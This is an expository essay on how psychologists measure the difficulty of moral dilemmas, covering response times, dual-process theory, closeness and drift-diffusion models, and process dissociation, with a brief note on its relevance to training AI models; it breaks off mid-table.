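# Measuring how hard a moral question is: response time, conflict, confidence and disagreement

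## What makes a moral question hard, and how is it measured?

Psychologists who study moral judgment usually give people a short hypothetical case and record what they choose. Some cases are much harder than others, and psychologists have several ways to measure the difference. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed online participants many pairs of patients and asked which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney.

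| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained from the transplant | 20 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly working hours afterwards | 30 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | normal | overweight | underweight | obese |

Nearly everyone gives the kidney to A rather than B, but people split almost evenly between C and D. Most people think four of the five facts listed about each patient favor A, and only the longer working week favors B. In the second pair, C has a dependent and has waited longer, while D has more years of life and work ahead, and it is unclear how to weigh these facts against each other. The amount of information doesn't explain the difference, because both pairs list five facts about each patient and the patients differ on all five.

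### Sacrificial dilemmas

Much of the research uses sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one or a few people would save more people. These dilemmas derive from the runaway tram case in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967). The driver can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on one and one man on the other. Foot, a philosopher, asked why the driver may sacrifice one person for five when a judge may not frame an innocent man to stop a murderous riot. She proposed that the driver faces two duties not to injure, and should therefore do the least injury. The judge would have to injure someone to aid others, and she held that the duty to aid is generally weaker than the duty not to injure.

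Psychologists took their versions of the trolley problem from Thomson (1985), *The Trolley Problem*. In the switch case, a trolley with failed brakes is heading for five workmen, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the bystander is on a bridge over the track beside a very heavy man, and can stop the trolley only by pushing him into its path. In both cases, acting kills one person and saves five. Thomson held that the bystander may throw the switch but may not push the man, because pushing him off a bridge in itself infringes one of his rights, while turning a trolley does not in itself infringe anyone's.

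Experiments reduce all this to a few lines of text and a yes-or-no question. In *Individual and Environmental Correlates of Adolescents’ Moral Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas*, for example, participants marked each proposed action as morally acceptable or not. Answering no is called the deontological response because the harm would break a moral rule, while answering yes is called the consequentialist response because the harm leads to a better total outcome.

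Many psychology papers call the yes answer "utilitarian", after the theory that one should always do whatever produces the most welfare overall. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, objects to this label, and the objection seems right. Ordinary morality already gives weight to numbers, and most people think that a great enough harm can outweigh a rule, so one can approve of the switch without being a utilitarian. A utilitarian would also have to break any rule that stands in the way of the greatest total welfare, and count a stranger's welfare as heavily as that of their own child. "Deontological" and "consequentialist" are therefore best read as names for answers, not for the people who give them.

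Sacrificial dilemmas also differ in structure from the kidney pairs. In the trolley cases, one option is to do nothing, whereas in the kidney pairs one of the two patients has to get the kidney. Boerstler and colleagues caution that findings about one format may not apply to the other.

### Five markers of difficulty

A marker of difficulty is something measurable that researchers take as a sign that a moral question is hard. Five markers recur in the literature. Some describe a person, some an item (the testing term for a single case), and some a population.

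Response time is the time one person takes to answer one item, measured from when the question is presented. Averaging over people gives a figure for the item, and averaging over items gives a figure for the person, which is useful because some people are slow on every kind of item. The measurement depends heavily on when the clock starts. *In defense of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research* (Moore, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes a procedure in which subjects read the opening paragraph of a dilemma, pressed the space bar to bring up the proposed solution one sentence at a time, and then pressed one of two keys. In this procedure, a clock that starts at the first paragraph mostly measures reading, while one that starts at the last sentence misses any thinking people did before then.

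Response conflict occurs when a person facing a dilemma is pulled toward two incompatible answers at once. Someone on the footbridge might find it monstrous to push the man and also monstrous to let five people die. Researchers can't observe this conflict directly, so they infer it from slow answers, brain activity or patterns across many choices. The labels "high-conflict" and "low-conflict" can mislead because, as Kahane explains, psychologists assign them to dilemmas by how much their subjects disagree with one another. The case of a surgeon who could kill one healthy visitor and use the organs to save five patients counts as low-conflict because almost everybody says no, whether or not they felt torn.

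Low confidence and felt difficulty are both self-reported. A confidence rating records how sure someone is of their answer, and a difficulty rating records how hard they found the decision. Each rating is specific to one person and one item. A person can report one without the other, although it is convenient to treat them as a single marker. For example, *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) mentions cutting off one's own arm to survive, which is hard to do even for someone who knows that it is best.

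Some papers also use "difficulty" for a quantity calculated from participants' choices rather than rated by them. Boerstler and colleagues use a participant's choices to estimate how much weight that person gives to each fact about a patient. They then compute a total for each of the two patients and treat the pair as difficult when the totals are close. A clearer name for this is closeness, meaning how nearly equal two options are in a person's own weighing. Studies should test whether close decisions also feel hard rather than assume it in the definition.

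Response stability is how often a person repeats their usual answer when the same case returns. Low stability, or instability, is the marker. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, who also work with kidney cases, define it for a person *i* and a case *S* as

RS(*S*; *i*) = (times *i* chose their more frequent answer to *S*) / (times *i* saw *S*).

Someone who picks the same patient on eight occasions out of ten scores 0.8 for stability. With two options the score cannot fall below 0.5, but a person who tossed a coin on each of ten occasions would average about 0.62, because chance usually leaves one side ahead. Like the markers above, stability describes one person's response to one item, but measuring it requires asking more than once. Researchers shuffle the order of the facts and swap the patients between left and right, so that participants are less likely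 to recognize the case and repeat an answer from memory.

Rater disagreement is how much different people's answers to the same case vary. It describes a case in a particular population rather than any one person. When there are two options, the simplest measure is the share of choices that go to the more popular one. Boerstler and colleagues call a kidney case controversial when that share is below 75 percent. The share can vary by population, so a case that divides online volunteers might not divide transplant surgeons.

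Disagreement between people is an unreliable sign of conflict within each person. An even split between C and D could arise because half of the population firmly favors C and the other half D, with everyone quick, confident and stable, or because every person is torn and picks C about half the time. A survey that asks each person once would get the same result from both populations.

### Three explanations

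Even if every marker indicates that a case is hard, there are at least three possible explanations for why it is hard.

A moral question is cognitively difficult when there is a lot to work out or the working out is complex. For example, forty kidney patients might each have a relative who is willing to donate but has an incompatible blood type. Everyone at the hospital agrees that the relatives should swap recipients in whichever way saves the most lives. No values clash, and there is a maximum number of lives the swaps can save, but working out by hand which swaps achieve it might take days.

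Some moral questions are hard because of value conflict, meaning that real moral considerations support opposite answers. Schechter, in *Difficult Cases and the Epistemic Justification of Moral Belief*, gives the example of choosing between a public and a private school for one's child. A parent could know all about the teaching, the social differences and the effect on public finances, and still be unsure what to do, because the considerations conflict and it is not obvious how strong each one is or how to weigh them against each other.

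Indeterminacy is the absence of any fact about which answer is right. Thomson's variations on the switch case suggest what this might look like. In one, the bystander can throw the switch only by using a nail file that belongs to the man on the side track. Some people find it clear that the bystander may do so, presumably because a right over a nail file is trivial, whereas the right not to be thrown off a bridge is stringent. Stringency comes in degrees, so a long series of cases could lead in small steps from using the nail file to pushing a man off a bridge. Thomson expects borderline cases where degrees are involved, and thinks the concepts needed to solve the trolley problem are imprecise. Believers in moral indeterminacy go further and hold that, for some case in the middle, there is no fact about whether the bystander may act. Philosophers dispute this, and Chang, for example, considers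 indeterminacy an unpromising account of hard choices.

A question can be difficult and still have an answer. Schechter notes this in passing, likening difficult moral questions to difficult problems in mathematics. The explanations also don't exclude one another. Anyone choosing between C and D has to keep ten facts in mind and weigh a dependent relative against ten years of life, and perhaps there is no fact about exactly how many years of life outweigh one dependent. More time and a better memory would help with keeping track of the facts and might help somewhat with the weighing, but they couldn't help anyone find an exact number of years if there isn't one.

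### Missing facts and noise

People can also hesitate or waver for reasons that make moral difficulty harder to measure, such as missing facts. In another of Schechter's examples, whether one may eat certain kinds of meat depends partly on how unpleasant the lives of "humanely raised" chickens are. Better information about chickens would remove that part of the difficulty. Experimenters try to avoid this problem by stipulating the facts, but readers can doubt them. Foot already noted that in real life the man on the track might find a foothold and survive. Thomson imagined that the five "workmen" could turn out to be Mafia members who had tied the one to the track themselves. A participant might also hesitate in the footbridge case because they doubt that a human body would stop a trolley, which is a question of physics.

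The other nuisance is noise, meaning variation in answers or response times that does not reflect the person's view of the case. To catch inattention, the obvious source, Boerstler and colleagues included pairs in which the transplant would shorten one patient's life, and discarded every session in which a participant failed such a check. They also dropped response times more than three standard deviations beyond the mean, since a person who takes several minutes over one pair may well have been interrupted.

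The effect of text length on response time is easy to overlook. Moore and colleagues note that in an influential 2001 set of dilemmas by Greene and colleagues, the cases involving direct physical harm were longer and more complex than the others. Any difference in response time between the two groups could therefore have come from reading. Moore and colleagues used a direct and an indirect version of each dilemma and matched the length of the two proposed actions to within two words.

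Instability is harder to correct for, because a person who answers differently on Thursday than on Monday may have thought about the question in between. Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes of mind from arbitrary ones due to fatigue or wandering attention, but concede that it is difficult to tell which has occurred from a record of choices alone.

### Why a scale of difficulty matters

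Measuring the difficulty of moral questions matters for training AI models. Developers often train a model on examples that people have labeled with the right answer, which works best when people can label them reliably. Easy-to-hard generalization is how well a model trained only on easy examples does on hard ones. If it does well, developers could train it on questions people can answer and then rely on it, to some extent, for questions people find difficult. Testing this for morality requires moral cases sorted by difficulty, so that experimenters can train the model on the easy cases and test it on the hard ones.

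The choice of marker determines what the experiment tests. If the experimenter sorts cases by response time, those ranked hardest may just be the ones with the longest texts. If the experimenter sorts by rater disagreement, the cases ranked hardest are those on which people give different answers, so it is unclear which answers should count as correct when grading the model. How serious this problem is depends on why the cases are hard. If the difficulty is purely cognitive, a right answer exists and a patient panel of experts may find it. If values conflict, the graders have to choose how to weigh the considerations, and other reasonable graders might weigh them differently. If a case is indeterminate, there is no right answer, so a low score on it would not be evidence against the model.

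Leaving out the hard cases also has a drawback. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person's answers to close cases are the most informative about where that person draws the line, and a model meant to learn someone's moral views has to learn where that line is.

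## Why do some dilemmas take longer to answer?

Response time is the easiest marker of difficulty to collect, because the computer that records an answer can also time it. The obvious explanation for a slow answer is that the person found it hard to choose, but in the 2000s psychologists often took slow answers to sacrificial dilemmas as a sign that the person had used reasoning to override a gut reaction.

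### A gut reaction and an override

The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues developed this account, which they call the dual-process theory of moral judgment, in papers from 2001, 2004 and 2008. Greene (2009) summarizes it in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* as the view that automatic emotional responses drive deontological answers, while controlled cognitive processes drive consequentialist ones. Controlled processes are slow and effortful, and they depend on working memory, the limited store in which people hold information while they use it. On this view, pushing a man off a footbridge immediately feels wrong. Someone who approves of pushing him anyway has to override that feeling by thinking about the five lives, which takes time. Throwing a switch feels much less wrong, so there is little feeling to override.

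Greene and colleagues wanted to test the theory in a brain scanner, but the signal is too noisy to compare just two cases, so they wrote two sets of dilemmas. A dilemma counted as "personal" if the action would seriously injure a particular person or group and did more than deflect an existing threat. The rest were "impersonal". Greene describes the distinction as a guess about which features of the footbridge case matter, and expected to revise it.

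In the 2001 experiment, people who approved of a personal harm took longer to answer than people who disapproved of it. In impersonal dilemmas, both answers took about the same time. Greene and colleagues compared this delay to the one in the Stroop task, in which people are slow to name the ink color of the word "red" when it is printed in green, because the habit of reading interferes.

Using brain imaging, Greene, Nystrom and colleagues (2004), in *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*, found that difficult personal dilemmas engaged regions associated with abstract reasoning and cognitive control. One of these regions was more active when people gave the consequentialist answer. But the researchers used response times to decide which trials were difficult, so these results can't independently establish what a slow answer means. Quinlan and Cohen (2025),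 in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, add that the same regions are active in many other tasks, so activity there is weak evidence for any one theory of moral judgment.

Quinlan and Cohen also point out that it is unclear why an override should slow only one of the answers. If the gut reaction and the reasoning started together and whichever finished first determined the answer, the gut reaction would nearly always determine it. If people instead waited for both to finish, a "no" should be slow as well. Greene and colleagues need something in between, perhaps a quick "no" that people sometimes stop to check, but they never specified how the two processes compete in enough detail to predict actual response times.

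### What happened to the 2001 result

In *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*, McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009) examined the 2001 data one dilemma at a time. In some of the personal dilemmas, fewer than 5 percent of participants had approved of the harm. These were hardly dilemmas, since the harm had no compelling benefit, and people rejected it quickly. The quick rejections lowered the average time for "no", while almost no "yes" answers came from those items. Once McGuire and colleagues removed these dilemmas, the difference in response time between the two answers disappeared. The only remaining difference was that personal dilemmas took longer than impersonal ones, whichever answer people gave.

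Greene accepted that the original effect was an artifact and that the 2001 times did not support the theory. (Another psychologist, Liane Young, had already pointed out the same problem to him privately.)

*An assessment of the temporal dynamics of moral decisions* (Koop, 2013) gave many of the same dilemmas to 91 students and reproduced both the effect and its disappearance. The table gives mean response times in milliseconds.

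| | Yes to the harm | No to the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Personal, all dilemmas | 4,220 | 3,605 |
| Impersonal, all dilemmas | 3,092 | 3,362 |
| Personal, without near-unanimous dilemmas | 4,214 | 4,173 |
| Impersonal, without near-unanimous dilemmas | 3,742 | 3,415 |

Once the easy rejections were removed, the gap between response times for "yes" and "no" in personal dilemmas shrank from 615 milliseconds to 41. Nearly all of the change came from the "no" answers, whose average time rose by more than half a second.

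### Giving people something else to do

In his reply to McGuire and colleagues, Greene relied on a different kind of evidence. If consequentialist answers depend on controlled reasoning, then a second task that occupies working memory (known as cognitive load) should interfere with them but not with deontological answers. In the 2008 experiment, participants read personal dilemmas in which the harm had a clear benefit and people tended to disagree. Digits ran across the screen below the text, and participants in the load condition had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. Load slowed the consequentialist answers but not the deontological ones, which were slightly, though not significantly, faster.

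This is better evidence than the 2001 comparison because the experimenters imposed a load and observed its effect, and the result did not depend on the near-unanimous items. However, Quinlan and Cohen note that load did not change how often people gave each answer. If approving of the harm requires an effortful override, we would expect some people to fail at it when they are busy spotting digits.

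Later experiments that looked for that shift in the answers had mixed results. Trémolière and Bonnefon, whose work Quinlan and Cohen review, had participants memorize a pattern of dots before reading a dilemma. A harder pattern made people less willing to kill one person to save five, but it made no difference when the action would save five hundred. Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, ran much larger tests. Of about 1,100 participants, those who had to answer quickly gave the consequentialist answer 48.6 percent of the time, and those who had to wait gave it 45.3 percent. The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the one the override account predicts. A cognitive load experiment with 311 people also found no significant effect. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025) still describes the question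 as open.

A more direct approach is to ask people twice. In experiments by Bago and De Neys, also reviewed by Quinlan and Cohen, participants gave the first answer that came to mind and then answered again after thinking it over. They switched from a deontological answer to a consequentialist one in about 11 percent of cases, as the override account predicts, and gave the consequentialist answer both times in about 74 percent. So nearly nine in ten of the consequentialist answers given after reflection had also been the participant's first answer.

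### Moore and colleagues' defense

Moore and colleagues defended the theory with their length-matched pairs of personal and impersonal dilemmas. In one pair, a submarine crew is running out of air, and the only way to get more is to drop a hatch onto an unconscious colleague, either by shoving it open or by pressing an emergency switch. People answered the personal versions faster than the impersonal ones, the opposite of what McGuire and colleagues had found. The effect was fairly fragile. When Moore and colleagues repeated the analysis leaving out one dilemma at a time, it remained significant in only 75 percent of the repetitions.

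Quick answers to personal dilemmas are consistent with a fast emotional reaction, but they don't show that approving requires overriding that reaction. To test whether it does, Moore and colleagues examined the distribution of response times. Most answers to a dilemma take a similar length of time and a few take far longer, so a graph of the times has a long tail on the right. The ex-Gaussian model describes this shape by treating each response time as the sum of two random parts, one from a normal distribution with mean μ and the other from an exponential distribution with mean τ. The overall mean is μ + τ, and a larger τ makes the tail longer.

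In personal dilemmas, μ was about the same for approval (3,062 milliseconds) as for disapproval (3,115), but τ was higher for approval (1,925) than for disapproval (1,502). A typical approval was therefore about as quick as a typical disapproval, but approvals included more very slow answers. In impersonal dilemmas, τ was much smaller and hardly differed between the answers. Moore and colleagues interpret τ as a sign of response conflict because it also increases in tasks such as the Stroop task. They found a similar difference in τ between approval and disapproval among students at Princeton (1,875 against 1,531), and a smaller one that was not statistically significant among students in Hong Kong (2,214 against 1,977).

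This is probably the best remaining evidence from response times for the override account. The Princeton students approved of the harm in slightly more than half of the personal dilemmas, so their slow approvals can't be explained by approval being unusual. But the evidence is not strong, because anything that makes a few decisions very slow will lengthen the tail, not just an override. The significance tests are also hard to interpret, because they compare 24 sets of estimates that Moore and colleagues obtained by resampling almost the same data each time. When Moore, Clark and Kane first published these dilemmas in 2008, they concluded that their results did not support the idea that people must override an emotional reaction to approve of such harms.

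### Watching for a change of mind

If people first lean toward "no" and then override it, the change should be detectable in how they move a computer mouse. Koop tested this by having participants read a dilemma, click a box at the bottom of the screen to reveal the proposed action, and then move the mouse to "yes" or "no" in the two upper corners. Koop recorded the cursor's position 100 times a second. In earlier experiments with gambles, people who made a less usual choice had often started toward the other option. The override account predicts the same pattern in personal dilemmas, with people who answer "yes" first moving toward "no" and people who answer "no" moving there fairly directly.

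After dropping the near-unanimous dilemmas, Koop found no significant differences in how often the cursor crossed the midline between the two options. In personal dilemmas it crossed an average of 0.94 times on the way to "yes" and 1.03 times on the way to "no". In impersonal dilemmas the averages were 1.07 and 0.95.

Koop checked whether mouse movements were sensitive enough to reveal anything about moral decisions by regrouping the dilemmas according to how difficult participants had rated them. Paths were more curved and crossed the midline more often in the dilemmas people found difficult, so the method could pick up some differences. The extra time that personal dilemmas took showed up while the mouse was moving, not in the pause beforehand, which suggests that people hadn't already decided before they moved.

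A second experiment with 96 students used Moore and colleagues' dilemmas, and each corner of the screen now described an action and its result. The cursor crossed the midline more often on the way to the deontological answer than to the consequentialist one (1.57 times versus 1.31 in personal dilemmas). Koop warns against making much of this, since the effect largely disappears without a few dilemmas in which nearly everyone chose the consequentialist option. McGuire and colleagues had found the same problem in reverse.

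Participants had read most of the story before they clicked, and Koop admits that in the first experiment they could sometimes have guessed what was coming. Some may have had a gut reaction and overridden it while still reading. Koop concludes that if emotion and deliberation are separate processes, they seem to operate at the same time, but that the experiments can't determine whether they are separate.

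### Closeness

A simpler explanation is that people answer slowly when the two options seem about equally good to them. On this account, someone who strongly opposes pushing the man will say no quickly, someone who strongly favors it will say yes quickly, and someone in between will be slow whichever they choose.

Baron and colleagues (2012), in *Use of a Rasch model to predict response times*, tested this with a model from educational testing. The Rasch model gives each person an ability *A* and each test item a difficulty *D*, both on one scale. The probability that the person gets the item right is

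P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A − D))).

For dilemmas, *P* is the probability of a consequentialist answer, *A* is a person's tendency to give such answers, and *D* is how strongly the dilemma discourages them. When *A* equals *D*, *P* is 0.5. *P* is 0.73 when *A* is one unit higher than *D*, 0.88 when *A* is two units higher, and 0.12 when *A* is two units lower.

The terms come from exams and can mislead here. A high *A* does not mean that someone has done well, and most people find a dilemma with a very high *D* easy and say no. The model also treats the two answers symmetrically. Reversing the signs of *A* and *D* turns P into the probability of a deontological answer, and the reversed *A* could be called deontological "ability" without changing anything else. A single *A* also cannot show whether someone who often says yes cares a lot about outcomes or little about rules. That would require measuring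 the two pulls separately.

Baron and colleagues applied the model to five data sets that three of them had collected for other purposes. Answers were slowest when *A* and *D* matched, with yes and no taking equally long. If consequentialist answers required an extra step, they should have been slower even then. People with a low *A* took longer on dilemmas with a low *D*, and people with a high *A* on those with a high *D*. Among both the yes and the no answers, the slowest were those that were improbable under the model.

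This also explains a finding that had puzzled Greene. He and his colleagues split the participants in their 2008 experiment by how often they gave consequentialist answers. Without load, people who often gave consequentialist answers were faster to give them than deontological ones, while people who rarely gave them were slower. Greene suggested that some additional process speeds up the first group. Closeness explains both patterns, because people are slow when they give an answer that is unusual for them. It doesn't explain why load slowed only consequentialist answers, which Greene and his colleagues found in both groups.

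The same pattern appears across kinds of cases. In *Action Modulates the Conscious Reasoning Process of Moral Judgment*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had 44 students judge how a character resolved a difficult situation. When the character actively harmed someone, 13 percent of the answers were "yes", and these took 6.6 seconds on average, against 2.9 seconds for "no". When the character allowed harm to happen, 27 percent were "yes", and these took 4.4 seconds, against 3.3 for "no". When nobody came to harm, 93 percent were "yes", and these took 2.9 seconds. Leng and colleagues present the slow approvals as support for deontological principles, but the times would also fit if unusual answers are slow.

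### How a preference becomes a response time

Sequential-sampling models predict how long a person takes to answer as well as which answer they give, whereas the Rasch model predicts only the answer. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, compare sequential-sampling models to a tug-of-war in the mind, which takes longer when the sides are evenly matched and which the weaker side sometimes wins. The most common version is the drift-diffusion model, in which a running total starts at zero and drifts toward one answer at an average rate *v*, while random noise pushes it up and down. The person gives one answer if the total reaches *a* first and the other if it reaches −*a* first. Here *v* is the strength of the person's preference, and *a* is their caution, meaning how much evidence they require before answering.

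If the noise has a variance of one per unit of time, the mean decision time is (*a*/*v*) tanh(*av*), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that rises from 0 toward 1. When *v* is zero, the mean is *a*². The probability of choosing the preferred answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−2*av*)), which is the Rasch formula with 2*av* in place of *A* − *D*. The times in the table are in arbitrary units and do not include the time spent reading or pressing the key.

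| Caution *a* | Strength of preference *v* | Mean decision time | Chance of the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 88% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.48 | 98% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.36 | 95% |

In the first three rows, people get faster as their preference gets stronger. The cautious person in the last row takes longer on a fairly clear case (1.36) than a less cautious person takes on a case that is exactly even for them (1.00). Anyone who compared only these two times would conclude that the clearer case was harder.

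The model can also reproduce the 2001 artifact. Suppose people with a caution of 1 answer 100 even cases and 100 clear cases in which they favor "no" with a strength of 2. They will say yes to about 50 of the even cases and 2 of the clear ones, and no to the rest. Across all 200 cases, a "yes" takes 0.98 units on average and a "no" takes 0.66. Yes and no take equally long within each set, and the "no" average is lower only because it includes nearly all of the clear cases. The combined averages therefore make it look as though saying yes requires additional work.

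In this simplest version of the model, a person's improbable answers to a given case are no slower than their probable ones, which does not quite fit what Baron and colleagues found. The model does fit if strength of preference varies from moment to moment, because the improbable answers then come mostly when the preference is weak and the person answers slowly.

Konovalov and Krajbich tested the basic prediction in choices about gambles, delayed payments and sharing money. They estimated each person's preferences from their choices and worked out which offers that person should find equally attractive. In every data set, response times peaked around those offers.

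### Can slowness show which answer is intuitive?

Intuitive processes are probably fast, but a fast answer isn't necessarily intuitive, because people also answer quickly when the choice is easy. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, illustrate this with two experimenters who want to know whether people intuitively prefer ale or bourbon. One happens to offer excellent ales and mediocre bourbons, and finds that people choose ale faster. The other offers mediocre ales and excellent bourbons, and finds that people choose bourbon faster. The difference in speed reflects the quality of the drinks on offer, so neither result shows which drink people intuitively prefer.

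Krajbich and colleagues then showed the same thing in real data. In one experiment, 25 people each chose 70 times between an option that gave more money to themselves and one that gave more to somebody else. Selfish choices took 2,822 milliseconds and generous ones 3,100. People made the selfish choice 64 percent of the time, so the experiment contained more easy selfish choices than easy generous ones, and the difference in speed doesn't necessarily mean that selfishness is intuitive. The gap was larger for participants who were more selfish overall, and close to zero for those who chose each option about half the time. Once the researchers took into account how strongly each person preferred one option to the other, the type of choice made no difference to response time.

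Krajbich and colleagues could also produce a difference in response time by selecting which trials to analyze. In an experiment on choosing between $25 now and a larger sum later, people took about equally long to choose either option. When the researchers kept only the trials with an attractive immediate offer, choosing the immediate money became significantly faster, taking 1,152 milliseconds compared with 1,257 for choosing the later sum. Finally, they repeated a well-known study in which people who contributed more to a common pool had decided faster. The original researchers took this as a sign that cooperation is intuitive. By varying how much each contribution paid out, Krajbich and colleagues could reproduce the correlation, eliminate it or reverse it.

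Rosas, Bermúdez and Aguilar-Pardo (2019), in *Decision conflict drives reaction times and utilitarian responses in sacrificial dilemmas*, applied this approach to sacrificial dilemmas. In every case, one person kills another up close, but the reasons vary in strength. In the case with the weakest reason, someone pushes a bystander with a nosebleed into a shark pool so that the sharks leave five other people alone. In other cases, the killing saves 100,000 people, or the victim will die anyway or is about to throw a grenade at five people. Participants rated on four-point scales how right or wrong the killing was and how much conflict they had felt.

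Every case combines an up-close killing with a benefit in lives, so Rosas and colleagues argue that the override account gives no reason to expect more conflict in some cases than in others. In each of their three studies, people reported the most conflict when the reasons for killing were of middling strength. They reported the least when those reasons were strongest. The shark case came second lowest, though it did not differ significantly from the middling cases. People who leaned toward approval felt more conflict than those who leaned toward disapproval in the shark case, but less in the grenade case. This reversal is hard to explain if conflict comes from suppressing a gut reaction against killing. Defenders of the override account could reply that saving 100,000 people prompts stronger reasoning than saving five, and Rosas and colleagues accept that one might combine the two models.

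Rosas and colleagues measured response times in only one study, with 80 participants in Bogotá. The reversal between the shark and grenade cases appeared in the response times too, but the expected hump did not. People who called a killing "totally right" reported little conflict but did not answer especially quickly. Across all answers, the correlation between response time and reported conflict was only 0.28, so neither measure is a good substitute for the other.

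Dual-process theorists replied that Krajbich and colleagues had criticized only one version of the theory. Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016), in *Rethinking fast and slow*, agree that one cannot call an answer intuitive because it was fast. They call this inference the labeling fallacy and say that many dual-process theorists already reject it. In the version they prefer, people deliberate because they notice that two initial responses conflict. For example, a problem might state that Paul belongs to a group made up almost entirely of nurses, then describe him in a way that sounds like a doctor. Most people go with the description, but in one experiment they took about five seconds longer to do so when it conflicted with the group's makeup than when the two agreed.

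Pennycook and colleagues admit that closeness can also explain that delay, but they think it has more trouble explaining another result. When the numbers became less extreme (700 to 300 instead of 995 to 5), the delay shrank for people who went with the description, but people who went with the numbers took just as long as before. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that the first group now more often failed to notice any conflict, while the second group still had to set aside an equally vivid stereotype.

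So it may still be worth using response times in experiments that vary only the conflict. Bialek and De Neys did something similar with moral dilemmas in *Dual processes and moral conflict* (2017), comparing cases in which the rule and the outcome pointed in different directions with cases in which they agreed. People were less confident and reported more difficulty when the two conflicted, and giving them a demanding second task did not change this. They conclude that both answers come to mind intuitively. In their version of dual-process theory, a slow "yes" no longer shows that someone has used reasoning to overrule a gut reaction.

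### Other reasons for a slow answer

Even if closeness is the right account of why moral decisions take time, a response time also includes things that have nothing to do with the decision. Text length is the simplest to deal with: experimenters can match the texts or, as Rosas and colleagues did, start the clock only when the question appears. (A language model's reasoning trace, the text it writes before answering, may have a similar problem if longer cases lead to longer traces.)

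Slow readers and cautious people are slow on everything. The usual correction is to compare each person with themselves, by subtracting their average time or using a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each participant their own baseline. This works well for reading speed if the texts are equally long, but less well for caution, which doesn't add the same amount of time to every case. In the drift-diffusion model, raising *a* from 1 to 1.5 adds 1.25 units to an even case but only 0.26 to one with a strength of 2. Taking the logarithm of response times helps somewhat, because it turns differences into ratios and shortens the long tail of slow responses, but the ratios still differ (2.25 against about 1.55). A better solution is to estimate caution separately by fitting the model to both answers and times. The answers help distinguish cautious people, who are slow but consistent, from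 people with weak preferences, who are slow and inconsistent.

Giving up is more troublesome because it makes hard cases look easy. A participant who sees no way to decide may press any key, so some of the hardest cases may get the fastest responses. Attention checks and a minimum response time won't catch someone who thinks for two seconds, decides the case is hopeless and picks at random. To detect this, researchers would have to look at the participant's confidence or ask the question again later.

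Fernandez, Erickson and colleagues (2025) avoided several of these problems in an experiment on medical decisions, *Evaluating Risk and Benefit Sensitivity for Cognitive Treatments*. They asked 425 online participants to imagine being a doctor who can recommend a treatment for a patient with a problem such as poor memory. Each of the 75 trials showed a three-colored bar instead of a story. The sizes of the colored sections gave the chances that the treatment would cure the problem, make it twice as bad or do nothing. Participants therefore had almost nothing to read, and easy and hard cases did not differ in length. The researchers discarded answers that took less than 250 milliseconds or more than 90 seconds, log-transformed the remaining response times and analyzed them with a mixed-effects model.

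Participants recommended treatments faster when the chance of a cure was higher, and rejected them faster when the chance of harm was higher. Fernandez and colleagues interpret this as an effect of strength of preference. The average times to recommend a treatment (1.83 seconds) and to reject one (1.72 seconds) did not differ significantly.

The results only partly fit closeness, though. A higher risk should also make people slower to recommend a treatment, since it brings the two options closer together, but the estimated effect was slightly in the other direction and not significant. A higher chance of a cure also did not slow rejections. The analysis was exploratory, and Fernandez and colleagues had excluded anyone who gave the same answer on at least 90 percent of the trials, because their statistical model could not estimate reliable weights for them. Some of those excluded were probably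 not paying attention. Others may have had very strong views about risky treatments, and if closeness is right, they should have been among the fastest to answer.

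## Can the pull of rules and the pull of outcomes be measured separately?

When two options seem about equally good, people might answer slowly because both pull on them strongly or because neither does. Neither response time nor a yes-or-no answer distinguishes these possibilities. Suppose two people refuse to push a man off a footbridge to save five others. One is horrified at the thought of pushing him and almost as horrified at letting the five die. The other is fairly indifferent to both and leans slightly toward doing nothing. They give the same answer, but only the first experiences much response conflict. To tell them apart, researchers have to measure the pull of the rule and the pull of the outcome separately.

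### Process dissociation

In *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, Conway and Gawronski (2013) tried to measure the two pulls separately with process dissociation, a method psychologists had first used to study memory. It requires two versions of each dilemma. In the clashing version (usually called incongruent), the harm breaks a moral rule but leads to a better outcome. In the agreeing version (usually called congruent), the harm breaks the same rule but achieves too little to justify it, so the rule and the outcome both count against it. In an example from *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020), people judge whether it is acceptable to sacrifice animals in experiments that could lead to a life-saving drug (the clashing version) or to a cosmetic that keeps skin smooth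 (the agreeing version).

The method assumes that the outcome determines a person's answer with probability *U*. If it doesn't, the rule determines the answer with probability *D*. If neither does, the person accepts the harm. In an agreeing case, a person therefore rejects the harm if the outcome determines the answer, or if it doesn't and the rule does:

rejection rate in agreeing cases = *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*.

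In a clashing case, the outcome favors the harm, so the person rejects it only if the outcome doesn't determine the answer and the rule does:

rejection rate in clashing cases = (1 − *U*)*D*.

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves *U*, and dividing the rate of rejecting harm in clashing cases by 1 − *U* gives *D*. Suppose Maria rejects the harm in 90 percent of agreeing cases and 60 percent of clashing ones. Her *U* is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, and her *D* is 0.60/0.70 = 0.86. Tom also rejects the harm in 60 percent of clashing cases, but in only 65 percent of agreeing ones.

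| | Rejects harm, agreeing cases | Rejects harm, clashing cases | *U* | *D* |
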